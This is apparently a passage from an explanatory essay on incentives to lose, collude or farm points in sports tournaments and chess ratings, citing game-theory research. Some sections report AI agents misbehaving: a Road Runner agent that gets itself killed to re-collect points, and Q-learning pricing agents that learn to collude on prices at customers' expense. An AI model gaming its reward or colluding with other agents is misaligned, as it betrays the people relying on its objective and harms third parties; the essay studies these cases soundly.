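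The winner of Group A would play the runner-up of Group C in the quarter-finals, and the runner-up would play the winner of Group C, so first place would normally be better. But Group D had already finished, and another strong Chinese pair had come second, which put them in the top half of the draw. The runner-up of Group A would go into the bottom half and could not meet them before the final. Kendall and Lenten report a belief that both pairs in Group A were looking this far ahead. The Chinese pair in Group A had a further reason to finish second, because both Chinese pairs could then reach the final.

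This also changed the incentives in Group C, whose winner would have to play the Chinese pair next if that pair came second in Group A. A second South Korean pair then tried to lose its last group match, against an Indonesian pair. Officials disqualified all four pairs for "not using one's best efforts to win a match" and for conduct "clearly abusive or detrimental to the sport".

Kendall and Lenten point out that playing the last matches of each group at the same time, as football tournaments do, would not have helped, because the top two in both groups had already qualified. They suggest holding the quarter-final draw only after all the group matches.

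Losing to get a better draw is a gamble. At the 2014 basketball World Cup, Australia led Angola 42–29 at half-time in its final group match, rested its key players and lost 91–83. Australia finished third in its group, so it could not meet the United States until the semi-finals. It then lost its next match to Turkey by one point. An investigation cleared Australia of tanking, and a team that has already qualified may have honest reasons to rest its best players.

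At the 1998 South-East Asian football championship, Thailand and Indonesia had both already reached the semi-finals when they played each other. The winner would face the hosts, Vietnam, and the loser would face Singapore, which looked easier to beat. With the score at 2–2, the Indonesian player Mursyid Effendi deliberately scored for Thailand. FIFA, which had not punished Barbados for its own goal, fined both teams and banned Effendi from international football for life. One difference is that Barbados, unlike Effendi, was trying to win the match. Csató agrees with FIFA's leniency towards Barbados, partly because the own goal did not harm the third team, Puerto Rico, which would have been eliminated anyway.

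Csató treats Barbados v Grenada as a case where a worse result was certain to leave a team better off under the rules. That is true of the final scores, since a 2–2 draw after 90 minutes was better for Barbados than a 2–1 win. When Barbados scored the own goal three minutes earlier, it was still a gamble, though probably a good one. A Philippine basketball player tried the same manoeuvre at the 2014 Asian Games, shooting at his own basket to force overtime against Kazakhstan because his team needed a bigger winning margin. Under the rules of FIBA, basketball's world federation, a deliberate basket at the wrong end doesn't count.

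A team may also do better by winning narrowly than by winning by a large margin, and this can eliminate a third team. In Poland's group at the 2014 European handball championship, three of the four teams would advance, carrying forward only the results of their matches against one another. Poland had lost to Serbia and France and had to beat Russia to stay in the tournament. It would keep the two points from that win if Russia also advanced, but would have no points if Serbia advanced instead.

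Serbia still had to play France. If Serbia lost, a Polish win by one or two goals would eliminate Serbia, and a win by four or more would eliminate Russia. Poland therefore had nothing to gain from winning by more than three goals, and might lose two points by doing so. Poland led 23–18 in the 52nd minute and won 24–22. Serbia lost to France and was eliminated. Csató suggests only that the incentive may have influenced the result. This caution is right, because a five-goal lead in handball can also shrink when both teams are trying.

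### What can make a competition strategyproof

Rules are *strategyproof* if no contestant can gain by performing worse than it could. VoxEU's *World Cup football and game theory*, a column by Dmitry Dagaev and Konstantin Sonin, notes that a team can't gain by losing if only one tournament is being played and the ranking rule is reasonable. A rule that can turn 2–2 into 4–2 is presumably not reasonable. An incentive to lose usually arises when the results of one stage or tournament affect another.

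In *Can strategizing in round-robin subtournaments be avoided?*, Pauly (2014) studies competitions in which the top two in each group advance, as in Olympic badminton and the football World Cup. He proves that no such format can be strategyproof and also meet several other reasonable conditions. Csató (2020) reports in *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* that Vong showed in 2017 that rules can prevent manipulation only if just the top-ranked player in each group advances. When two places are available, a contestant already sure of one may prefer finishing second to finishing first.

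Dagaev and Sonin (2018), in *Winning by Losing*, study systems that combine leagues and knockout cups. They prove that such systems generally give some team a reason to lose when the prizes are noncumulative, meaning that a team that wins the same prize twice receives it only once. For example, a football club may qualify for a European competition through both its national league and the national cup. If its spare place goes to the next club in the league, a club just below the qualifying places will want the cup winner to finish high in the league. If the two meet late in the season, the lower club may do better to lose.

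Csató's 2020 paper examines qualifying competitions that compare teams from different groups. European qualifying for the 2018 football World Cup had nine groups of six, and the eight best runners-up went into a play-off. The organisers compared the runners-up without counting their results against the last-placed team in each group. Csató takes the real results up to the last two rounds and invents the remaining results in Bulgaria's group. Bulgaria plays Luxembourg last and finishes second in the group whether it wins or draws.

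| | Bulgaria wins 1–0 | Bulgaria draws 1–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria's points in its group | 18 | 16 |
| Last-placed team | Luxembourg | Belarus |
| Bulgaria's points against that team | 6 | 3 |
| Points that count in the comparison | 12 | 13 |
| Rank among the nine runners-up | 9th | 5th |

Bulgaria gets two fewer points by drawing with Luxembourg than by winning, but the draw takes it to the play-offs. It lifts Luxembourg above Belarus, which is now bottom of the table, so Bulgaria's results against Luxembourg count and its results against Belarus don't. This helps Bulgaria because it had won its first match against Luxembourg and taken only three points from Belarus. Csató proves that using the same ranking criteria within and between groups isn't enough to prevent this, because it also matters which matches count. He identifies nine real qualifying competitions with this flaw.

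A later result shows how a designer can remove one incentive to lose. Organisers often *seed* the teams in a draw, sorting them by past performance so that the strongest don't all meet early. Each team has a coefficient that summarises its past results. A team moves up in the seeding if the other qualifiers have low coefficients, so it may want to choose who qualifies with it.

*A paradox of tournament seeding* (Csató, 2022) illustrates this with the 2018 World Cup, again with some results changed. Uruguay, 17th in the world ranking, is going to finish second in South American qualifying. If it loses to Paraguay (34th), Paraguay rises to fifth place and goes into a play-off against New Zealand, while Peru (10th) goes out. Peru's exit moves Uruguay from the third group of seeds to the second. This would probably help Uruguay a good deal, since in the real tournament seven of the eight teams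 in the second group of seeds got past the first stage, compared with two of the eight in the third.

Csató proves that a qualifying league avoids this problem if it meets any one of three conditions. The first is that only one team qualifies, so it has no fellow qualifiers to choose. The second is that every team qualifies, so no team can affect which others do.

Under the third condition, each qualifier is seeded by the highest coefficient among all the teams that finished below it in the league, instead of by its own coefficient. Suppose A finishes above B. Every team below B is also below A, so the highest coefficient below A can't be smaller than the highest below B. If the two are equal, the team that finished higher gets the better seeding. Qualifiers from the same league are therefore always seeded in the order in which they finished. A team can't rise in that order by losing a match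 on purpose, so losing can't reduce the number of qualifiers seeded above it and gains it nothing. In the example, Uruguay would be seeded behind only the winner of the South American league, whether Peru or Paraguay took the last place.

The proof covers only attempts to improve a seeding. A team that knows the draw in advance, as the badminton players did, could still prefer to finish second.

### How often losing would pay

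A proof that a team can benefit from losing does not show how often this happens, and some of the examples are far-fetched. Bulgaria's example requires Belarus to beat the Netherlands 7–0 and Bulgaria to beat France 8–0. Csató admits that seeding rules rarely give a team a reason to lose that it could recognise beforehand. He suspects that organisers would have changed the rules long ago if they did so more often.

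In *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility*, Csató (2022) estimates how often this happens in one competition, European qualifying for the 2022 World Cup. The 55 teams played in ten groups. The group winners qualified directly and the runners-up went into play-offs. Two more play-off places were reserved for teams that had won their group in an earlier competition, the Nations League, but finished outside the top two in qualifying. These places went to the two such teams ranked highest in the Nations League. A team lower in that ranking therefore wanted the teams above it to finish in the top two of their qualifying groups, because they then wouldn't need the reserved places.

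The draw put Albania in the same qualifying group as Hungary, which ranked above it in the Nations League. Albania had little chance of finishing in the top two. Csató considers it a reasonable plan for Albania to lose both matches against Hungary and try its hardest against every other team.

To find out how often such a plan would work, he simulated the draw and all the matches ten million times, rating each team's strength on past results. After each run, he looked for the Nations League winner that had just missed the play-offs. If its group included a higher-ranked rival that had taken one of the reserved places, he gave the rival 100 extra goals in each of their two matches. He then checked whether the rival now finished in the top two and freed its place.

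A team would have benefited from losing in about 1.4 per cent of the runs. More than half of these cases, 0.8 per cent of all runs, involved Slovenia losing to Hungary. The two teams had about a 10 per cent chance of being in the same group, so when they were, Slovenia would have benefited from losing to Hungary about 8 per cent of the time. Keeping 14 pairs of teams apart in the draw reduced the overall figure to less than 0.013 per cent.

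The 1.4 per cent figure covers cases where, in hindsight, losing would have helped a team if all other results had stayed the same. A team would seldom know this for certain before the match, and one that lost on purpose in the hope of benefiting might gain nothing. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often teams lose on purpose, and it applies to only one kind of incentive in one competition. Eight per cent is still a lot for a team that can see the possibility as soon as the draw is made.

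### An agent that gains by dying

In some contests, failing gives the competitor another attempt at something easier. After the men's team sprint at the 2012 Olympics, the British cyclist Philip Hindes said that he had crashed on purpose in an earlier round. He had started badly, and the rules allowed a restart if a rider fell. The British team later said that his remark was a misunderstanding, since English wasn't his first language.

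Reinforcement learning agents have learned to do something similar in Road Runner, an Atari game in which the player controls a bird that a coyote chases along a road. The bird scores points by eating seeds and knocking out the coyote (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017, *Trial without Error*). According to Gym's *Road Runner*, the documentation for a widely used version of the game, the bird starts with three lives and loses one if the coyote catches it or if it hits a hazard such as a truck or landmine.

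On the first level, the bird can easily outrun the coyote. But an agent can learn to get itself killed at a precise moment, after which it has to repeat part of the level. The agent scores more points on the repeated stretch than it would on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

Dying increased the agent's reward because the reward was the game's score, and the agent could earn points for the same stretch of road more than once. Losing a life cost it only the points that life might have brought later. Discounting probably made that loss count for even less. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Saunders and colleagues used, points a thousand steps away are worth almost nothing, while the points from repeating the first level come much sooner.

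The agent's weakness on the second level also mattered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repeated stretch is worth 10 points and the agent can collect only 2 points in the same time on the second level. Dying then scores more. If practice would eventually raise the 2 to 30, going on would be better, but an agent that keeps dying on the first level gets no practice on the second. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score even though a very different policy would score more. They add that a human player would never get stuck in it.

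Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, the Road Runner agent would give up its trick under the same reward once it learned to score enough points on the second level.

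## When two contestants gain from the same result

When Barbados scored its own goal, Grenada tried to spoil the plan. Such a plan is much easier to carry out if the opponent also benefits. A league table can make the same result good enough for both teams in a match, usually at the expense of a third team.

### West Germany v Austria

West Germany and Austria played the last match of their first-round group in Gijón at the 1982 football World Cup in Spain. Two of the four teams would advance. A win was worth two points, and goal difference separated teams level on points. Algeria, which had beaten West Germany 2–1 in its first match, had played its last group match the day before.

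| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | −5 |

West Germany had to win, since a draw would leave it a point behind Algeria. A win by one or two goals would send both West Germany and Austria through, because Austria would still have a better goal difference than Algeria. A 3–0 win would cut Austria's goal difference to 0, level with Algeria's, and Algeria would advance instead of Austria because it had scored more goals.

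West Germany scored after ten minutes. A second goal would have gained it nothing, and attacking risked an Austrian equaliser that would have put West Germany out. Austria didn't need to equalise, and attacking risked elimination if it conceded twice more on the break. For the remaining 80 minutes the players mostly passed the ball around in their own halves. Algeria complained to FIFA without success.

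Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement. In *Fixing match-fixing*, Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody can prove it afterwards, and that two teams who honestly played out a convenient result couldn't prove their innocence either. They add that awarding three points for a win would have made no difference at Gijón.

### Simultaneous kick-offs and tie-breakers

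FIFA responded by having the last two matches in each World Cup group kick off at the same time. In Gijón, both teams knew Algeria's final record and could work out which margins were safe. If the other match is still in progress, a margin that looks safe at half-time may not be safe at the end.

Chater and colleagues simulated 15,000 four-team groups, with two teams qualifying from each, for each of the three possible orders of play. With simultaneous kick-offs, the only collusion still possible was an agreement to draw. Teams had that opportunity in 0.9 to 1.8 per cent of last-round matches, depending on the order of play. The figure was lowest when the strongest team met the weakest in the last round.

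*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) identifies the situation in which both teams gain from a draw. Two teams with four points each meet, and the other two teams have one point each. A draw takes the leaders to five points, which neither of the others can reach. Germany and the United States met in this situation in 2014.

A draw can also be attractive when it doesn't guarantee qualification. Csató and Gyimesi compare a team's chance of qualifying after a win, a goalless draw and a defeat. If a defeat would lower that chance by more than a win would raise it, compared with a draw, the team should defend. They estimate that before Argentina played Poland in 2022, Argentina had a 72 per cent chance of qualifying with a goalless draw, 100 per cent with a win and zero with a defeat. Poland was certain to qualify with a goalless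 draw but had only a 31 per cent chance if it lost, so both teams had good reason to defend. In simulations of the 32-team World Cup, about 3 per cent of last-round matches gave both teams this incentive.

Tie-breakers can also create opportunities for collusion. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) examines rules that rank tied teams by their results against one another. Two teams can exploit such a rule if they meet in the last round and exactly three teams, including both of them, could finish tied on points.

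At the 2004 European Championship, Sweden and Denmark could both advance by drawing their match 2–2 or with a higher score. They had four points each before it. Italy had two and was expected to beat Bulgaria in a match played at the same time. If Italy won and Sweden and Denmark drew, all three teams would have five points and would have drawn with each other. The goals scored in the matches between them would then decide which team was eliminated. Italy had scored one, against Sweden, and Denmark had failed to score against Italy. A 0–0 draw would therefore eliminate Denmark, a 1–1 draw would leave Denmark and Italy level on those goals too, and a higher-scoring draw would eliminate Italy.

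The match finished 2–2, and both teams denied collusion. Kendall and Lenten suggest using goal difference across the whole group instead. Under that rule, Italy would still have gone out because it beat Bulgaria only 2–1, but a three-goal win would have put it through. FIFA used goal difference at the time but switched to head-to-head results for the 2026 World Cup.

### Australia v West Indies

At the 1999 Cricket World Cup, the top three teams in each group advanced to a second round, the Super Six, and carried forward only the points they had won against the other two qualifiers. Australia had already lost to New Zealand and Pakistan when it met West Indies in its last group match, and New Zealand still had a match to play. If Australia won and West Indies also qualified, Australia would take two points into the next round. If New Zealand qualified instead of West Indies, Australia would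 take none.

Net run rate separated teams that were level on points. It is the runs a team scores per over (six balls) minus the runs it concedes per over, across all its matches. West Indies were all out for 110, and the formula counted their innings as the full 50 overs, or 2.2 runs an over. Australia needed 111 to win, and the longer they took, the fewer runs per over West Indies would concede.

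Australia had 87 runs after 26 overs. Steve Waugh and Michael Bevan then took 14 overs and four balls to score the last 24, with three overs in a row that produced no runs at all. Kendall and Lenten calculate what would have happened if Australia had kept scoring at about four an over and finished after about 32 overs:

| Net run rate | Before the match | After the match | After a win in about 32 overs |
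|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| West Indies | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The slow finish left West Indies' net run rate 0.12 higher, and Australia's 0.21 lower, than a faster finish would have. Both teams now had six points, and New Zealand, with four points and a net run rate of 0.00, could join them by beating Scotland. Pakistan was already ahead of all three, so if New Zealand won, the team with the lowest rate would go out. Australia could accept a lower rate because it was safe as long as it stayed above West Indies.

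The plan, if there was one, failed because New Zealand played the next day and knew exactly what it needed. It bowled Scotland out for a low score, reached its target in 17 overs and five balls, and finished just ahead of West Indies. Australia could have made New Zealand's task harder by batting for longer. It could have taken up to 47 overs and two balls and still finished ahead of West Indies. Australia started the Super Six with no points and was at serious risk of elimination if it lost again, but it won the tournament.

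Kendall and Lenten found no proof that the captains cooperated. The captains would hardly have needed to, because Australia could slow down by itself and West Indies, who would have been much better off winning, only had to accept a slow defeat once they were losing. New Zealand was also luckier than Algeria because it played last. If the two matches had been played at the same time, New Zealand would not have known its target, though Australia would have known less about how far to slow down.

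### Two draws at the 2026 World Cup

FIFA originally planned to divide the 48 teams at the 2026 World Cup into 16 groups of three. One team in a group of three sits out the last match, which would have brought back the problem of Gijón. FIFA eventually chose 12 groups of four, with the top two in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advancing. Before the last group matches, AFP's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* (2026) explained that four points would almost certainly be enough to advance. Two teams with three points each could therefore expect to both advance if they drew.

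Paraguay and Australia were in this position when they met on 25 June, and they drew 0–0. beIN Sports' *Paraguay 0-0 Australia* (2026) gives their *expected goals*, the sum of each shot's estimated chance of scoring. Australia had 0.58 and Paraguay 0.25. Their combined 0.83 was the lowest of any match in the tournament up to then.

According to The Citizen's *Paraguay and Australia serve up a snoozefest*, both sides seemed content with the draw, but both coaches denied playing for it. The statistics don't show whether they did. Australia took 12 shots and had a chance to win in the 93rd minute. Expected goals measure the quality of the shots, so two cautious teams can produce the same figure as two teams that attack badly.

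Algeria and Austria met two days later in the last group to finish. A draw would put both teams through and eliminate Iran, but if either team lost, Iran would advance in its place. They drew 3–3. The match's combined expected goals were 3.06 according to beIN Sports (2026) and 2.60 according to FIFA (2026), which shows how much the estimates depend on the method. Either figure is more than three times the total for Paraguay and Australia.

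Algeria and Austria were level at 2–2 after an hour. The Indian Express' *How 3 minutes of madness in Austria-Algeria game ended Iran’s World Cup* (2026) describes how, near the end, Algeria passed the ball near the centre circle and Austria did not try to win it back. Then Riyad Mahrez scored for Algeria in stoppage time, and Austria, now facing elimination, equalised within moments.

Mahrez's goal is hard to explain as part of a deal. Algeria didn't need it to qualify, and a win would have put the team second, with a match against Spain, the European champions. The draw put Algeria third, with a match against Switzerland, which Skretta (2026), in *Austria, Algeria both advance at World Cup with stunning 3-3 draw*, considered potentially easier. The goal did protect Algeria against a late goal by Austria, which Austria went on to score.

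The two matches show that teams with the same incentive can play very differently. When a draw suits both teams, a goal by either one forces the other to attack. The incentive to stop playing is therefore strongest when the scores are level and little time remains, which is when Algeria and Austria slowed down.

Two matches cannot show whether the 2026 format made draws more common, or how Paraguay and Australia would have played if both had needed to win. To find out, researchers need to compare many matches with and without the incentive and allow for the teams' strengths, because evenly matched teams draw more often anyway. Csató and Gyimesi describe a study by Medina (2026), not yet peer-reviewed, in which teams that benefited from a draw drew more often. *Tournament schedules and incentives in a double round-robin tournament with four teams* (2022) cites earlier studies that found collusion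 in sumo wrestling and football.

### How well a rule can resist two teams

Several mathematicians have asked whether any rule could prevent two teams from gaining by fixing the match between them. They study a simpler contest than the World Cup, with one prize and no draws, in which every team plays every other team once. A *tournament rule* is a method for choosing the winner from the complete list of results, sometimes by lottery.

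*Condorcet-Consistent and Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules* (Schneider, Schvartzman and Weinberg, 2016) gives two conditions for a reasonable tournament rule. The rule should be *Condorcet-consistent*, meaning that a team that beats all the others is certain to win the prize. It should also be *monotone*, meaning that a team acting alone can't improve its chance of winning the prize by losing a match on purpose. An ordinary knockout bracket meets both conditions.

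Ideally, two teams would also be unable to raise their combined chance of winning the prize by changing the result of their match. Altman and Kleinberg proved in 2010 that no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee this.

Suppose three teams play each other, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their chances of winning the prize add up to 1, so at least one pair has a combined chance of no more than two thirds. Say that pair is A and B. If A deliberately loses to B, then B has beaten everyone, and a Condorcet-consistent rule must give B the prize. The pair's combined chance rises to 1, a gain of at least a third. The same is true of the other pairs, so every Condorcet-consistent rule lets some pair gain at least a third.

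Schneider and colleagues prove that a knockout bracket drawn at random never lets a pair gain more than this. With A, B and C, one team goes straight to the final and the other two play for the right to meet it:

| Straight to the final | Winner if all play honestly | Winner if A loses to B on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | B |
| C | C | B |

Fixing the match takes the prize from C in only one of the three draws, because in the other two the pair would have won it anyway. The general proof similarly matches every bracket in which a pair can gain with two in which it can't.

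The third applies only before anyone knows the draw. If A and B know that C has gone straight to the final, they can raise their combined chance from 0 to 1. Schneider and colleagues therefore suggest publishing brackets as late as possible, though they acknowledge that this would inconvenience spectators and athletes.

Giving the prize to the team with the most wins, as many leagues more or less do, is much worse. Suppose 21 teams have ten wins each and a lottery breaks the tie. Any two of them have a combined chance of 2 in 21, or about 10 per cent, of winning the prize. If the team that won their match had lost it on purpose, the other would have 11 wins and the prize. As the number of teams grows, the possible gain in the pair's combined chance approaches 1.

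*How Well Can Strategyproof Tournament Rules Resist Pairwise Manipulation?* (Ding, Li and Wang, September 2026) examines two stricter measures. The first is the factor by which a pair can multiply its combined chance of winning. A random knockout bracket puts no limit on this factor, because with more teams it can let a pair go from no chance to some chance. In the three-team example, the pair went from 2/3 to 1, a factor of 3/2, so no Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee less. Ding and colleagues prove that an existing rule, Randomized Death Match, limits the factor to 3/2 for any number of teams. It repeatedly picks two surviving teams at random and eliminates the loser of their match.

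The second measure compares the pair's gain with the losing team's loss. In the three-team example, if each team starts with a one-third chance, A gives up its third and the pair gains a third, so the ratio is 1. No Condorcet-consistent rule can guarantee a lower ratio. Among earlier rules with a limit that held for any number of teams, the lowest limit was 11. Ding and colleagues introduce a rule with a limit of 2. If a team reduces its own chance by 10 percentage points under this rule, the pair's combined chance can rise by at most 20 points.

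The rule scores teams on their own wins and on the strength of the teams they beat. It gives a bonus to any team that is the only one to have beaten another team. Such a team could make its opponent unbeaten by losing to it, so the bonus means it would give up more by losing. It is not known whether a limit between 1 and 2 is possible.

These results don't apply directly to Gijón, where two places were available. Austria lost the match but gave up nothing that mattered to it, whereas the losing team in the theorems usually sacrifices some of its own chance of the prize. A team might do that in return for a bribe or to help a teammate.

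### Programs that collude

Software can easily make the sacrifice if one person controls several contestants. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the iterated version, they play many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

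A team from the University of Southampton entered a large group of programs in a 2004 contest for this game. The programs recognised one another by a prearranged sequence of opening moves. One program, the helper, then kept cooperating while the other, the favoured program, kept defecting. When a helper met an outside program, it defected to hold down that program's score. The favoured programs took the top places, and many of the helpers finished near the bottom.

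The helpers' sacrifice reduced the group's total. Two programs that cooperate earn 6 points a round between them, while a helper and its leader earn only 5. But the contest ranked individual programs, and the leader earned 5 points a round instead of 3. Over 200 rounds against each of ten helpers, the leader would earn 10,000 points instead of 6,000.

The Southampton team designed its programs to collude, but the pricing agents in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) learned to do so without being told to cooperate. The agents set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each received only its own firm's profit as a reward, and they could not communicate.

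The agents used *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an entry for every combination of state and action. Here the state was the firms' most recent prices, and the action was the next price. Each entry estimates the return from choosing that price and then acting as well as possible. After each round, the agent moves the entry for the price it chose towards

profit + γ × (the highest entry for the new state),

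where γ is the discount factor. The agents experimented with different prices and gradually settled on prices above the competitive level.

High prices are harder to maintain than the truce at Gijón, because each firm can earn more in the short run by undercutting the other. Calvano and colleagues tested what kept prices high by forcing one agent to cut its price. The other agent cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices, which made undercutting unprofitable.

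Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm earns 10 a round at high prices. A firm that undercuts earns 15 once, then 5 in each of the next two rounds before prices recover. With γ at 0.95, it gains 5 immediately and loses 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² ≈ 9.3 later. An agent that values future profit this highly does better by keeping its price high.

The experiment used a simple simulated market, so it doesn't measure how often pricing software colludes in practice, but it does show that agents can learn to collude from separate rewards. Calling this reward hacking would be odd from the firms' point of view, since each agent earned the profit its owner wanted. The collusion harmed the customers, whose interests were not part of either agent's reward.

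## Inflating ratings, rankings and qualifying points

Contestants can also raise their scores by choosing which contests to enter. This works when a score builds up over many events, as chess ratings and Olympic qualifying points do. Organisers write the rules for each event but usually have little control over who enters. Similarly, companies that build AI models can choose which version of a model to enter on a public leaderboard.

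### Elo ratings and the 400-point rule

FIDE, the world chess federation, rates players by a method that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. The purpose of the system, according to FIDE (2023), is to produce "measurement information of the best statistical quality". The difference between two players' ratings gives each of them an *expected score*, where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a defeat as 0. After the game, a player's rating changes by

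K × (result − expected result),

where K controls how quickly ratings move. For a leading grandmaster, K is 10.

FIDE uses a table to convert rating differences into expected scores. A player's expected score is 0.50 against an opponent with the same rating, 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower, and 0.92 against one rated 400 points lower. A grandmaster therefore gains 10 × (1 − 0.76) = 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower, and drops 7.6 points after a loss to that player.

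Normally the method corrects itself. A player whose rating is too low scores better than the table predicts, so his rating rises. His expected score rises with it until it matches his real results, and his rating levels off.

The 400-point rule disabled this correction in very uneven games. FIDE treated any difference above 400 points as exactly 400, so a player's expected score never exceeded 0.92. A grandmaster gained 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points for every win against a much weaker opponent. If he scored 99 per cent against such opponents, he gained an average of 10 × (0.99 − 0.92) = 0.7 points a game. He could keep gaining at that rate however high his rating went, because his expected score stayed at 0.92.

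### Hikaru Nakamura's forty games

In 2025, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, wanted to play in the 2026 Candidates Tournament, whose winner challenges the world champion. One of the eight places was for the player with the highest average rating across the monthly lists from August 2025 to January 2026. FIDE's published rules also required the player to have at least 40 games that counted towards the lists from February 2025 to January 2026.

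Nakamura's rating was high enough, but by the middle of the year he had played only 18 games. To add more, he entered the Louisiana State Championship at the end of August and the Iowa Chess Open a few days later, Colodro (2025) reports in *Nakamura wins tournaments in Louisiana and Iowa*. He won all 12 of his games. Eleven counted, bringing his total to 29, because the first round in Louisiana used too fast a time limit.

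*October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that none of the opponents in those 11 games had a rating above 2250. The 400-point rule therefore applied to every win. Eleven wins at 0.8 points each make 8.8, and Nakamura's rating rose by nine to 2816, equalling his career best from ten years earlier.

The 40-game requirement was a proxy for being an active player, presumably at something like Candidates level. Nakamura made the trip to meet it, playing in what he himself called "Mickey Mouse" tournaments, and the nine rating points were a by-product. In November, *Nakamura shares first place at Dulles Open* (Colodro, 2025) still described Nakamura's six-month average as safely above that of his closest competitors. He would probably have qualified even if the wins had earned him no points, provided the games still counted towards the 40.

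Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has applied the full rating difference to players rated 2650 or above, of whom there were about 70 when the rule changed. FIDE says the amendment ensures that ratings at the top reflect performance "against a pool of statistically equal opponents". Its chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, summarised the change as "No more farming." *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) quotes him as saying that Nakamura had triggered the change but that at least five other players above 2650 had regularly played strings of very weak opponents in 2024 and 2025. He said the threshold was set at 2650 because grandmasters below it mostly play in large open tournaments, where they can't avoid low-rated opponents, and shouldn't suffer from the change.

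David Howell, a British grandmaster, called the reform "short-sighted and flawed". He argued that it would do the most harm to players who make a living from open tournaments, who would lose points or stay away, and the least to the very best players. He proposed a minimum average rating for the opponents of anyone trying to qualify for the Candidates.

Howell's proposal was a better response to Nakamura than FIDE's amendment, because it would have dealt with the easy games, while the amendment left him free to play more of them. He played 11 more in October and November, at open tournaments in Canada and the United States, which brought him to 40 games and secured him the Candidates place. However, Howell's rule would have done nothing about the other five players if they were collecting easy points for a reason other than the Candidates.

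### Was the new rule more accurate?

The case for capping the rating difference counted between two players depends on how often elite players beat much weaker ones. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who advises FIDE, counted the results of players rated between 2600 and 2799 against opponents below 2000. In 199 games from January 2022 to April 2023, the stronger players scored 192 points, or 96.5 per cent. Friedel (2025) gives these figures in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, along with Sonas's suggestion that a cap of 500 or 600 points might have matched reality better than no cap.

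The table below shows the calculated rating change per game under each rule for a player with a K of 10 who is about 800 points stronger than his opponent.

| Rule | Expected score | Win | Draw | Average if he scores 96.5% | Average if he scores 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400-point cap | 0.92 | +0.8 | −4.2 | +0.45 | +0.7 |
| 500-point cap | 0.96 | +0.4 | −4.6 | +0.05 | +0.3 |
| 600-point cap | 0.98 | +0.2 | −4.8 | −0.15 | +0.1 |
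| No cap | 1.00 | 0 | −5.0 | −0.35 | −0.1 |

The old rule gave elite players too many rating points for these games, but the new one gives them too few. A player with an expected score of 1.00 can't gain anything even by winning every game. The Polish grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja made this objection at the time, as TarjeiJS reports in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*. Macieja also complained that FIDE had published no analysis of the consequences. Sutovsky acknowledged that nobody had run simulations but thought they were unnecessary.

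Nakamura's results suggest that Sonas's figure is about right even for a player of his strength. He scored 5½ out of 6 and 4½ out of 5 in his last two events. Together with the 11 wins, that gave him 21 points from 22 games, or 95.5 per cent. The sample is very small, and at least one of the later opponents was a grandmaster.

Sonas was most concerned about the jump at 2650. With a typical score of 12½ from thirteen games against very weak opponents, a player just below 2650 would gain about 5 points, while a player just above it would lose about 5. A player at 2645 therefore has a reason to look for such games until he passes 2650, and to avoid them after that.

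FIDE had already tried two other ways to limit the gains. From January 2022 to February 2024, the 400-point rule could help a player in only one game per tournament, so Nakamura would have had two capped wins instead of eleven. FIDE dropped that limit in March 2024 as part of a wider effort to stop ratings drifting downwards. Since December 2024, it hasn't rated games in faster forms of chess if the players are 600 or more points apart and one of them is above 2600. This seems the neatest remedy, because the stronger player neither gains nor loses points by playing such games. But FIDE's software didn't apply the rule until September 2025. When FIDE corrected the ratings, the grandmaster Oleksandr Bortnyk accused it of stealing his points, and said he didn't "farm" but just played in blitz tournaments.

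In 2022, Ding Liren played 26 games in a month, in tournaments organised by the Chinese federation, to meet the activity requirement, which was then a minimum of 30 games. In 2023, Alireza Firouzja won all seven games at a local tournament in France in pursuit of the rating place. FIDE then began to use a six-month average rating. According to FIDE's *Changes to qualification paths for the Candidates Tournament*, this meant that nobody could rely on a "last chance" tournament in December. The change made late rating gains less useful but did not stop players from seeking out easy games. In July 2026, FIDE abolished the rating place from the 2028 cycle onwards, according to Le360's *World chess body FIDE overhauls World Cup, Candidates qualification* (2026).

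### Finishing in the top thirty of a small field

Elizabeth Swaney, an American who skied for Hungary, qualified for the 2018 Winter Olympics in the women's halfpipe, where judges score skiers on their jumps and tricks. To qualify, a skier needed, among other things, a top-30 finish at a World Cup event. Few women compete in the halfpipe, and World Cup events often had fewer than 30 entrants, so a skier could often meet that condition just by completing a run. Swaney travelled to enough events to collect the ranking points she needed. At the Olympics she skied up and down the walls of the pipe with hardly any tricks, and finished last.

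A top-30 finish is strong evidence of skill when a skier has beaten 70 others, but it is no evidence in a field of 25. Swaney's results showed that she could get to the events and stay on her feet. She broke no rule, and her recorded places were accurate. The organisers had used finishing position as a proxy for skill without considering how many people would be competing.

An obvious repair is to award fewer points in small fields, but this gives teams a reason to shrink the field.

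### The withdrawals at Lake Placid

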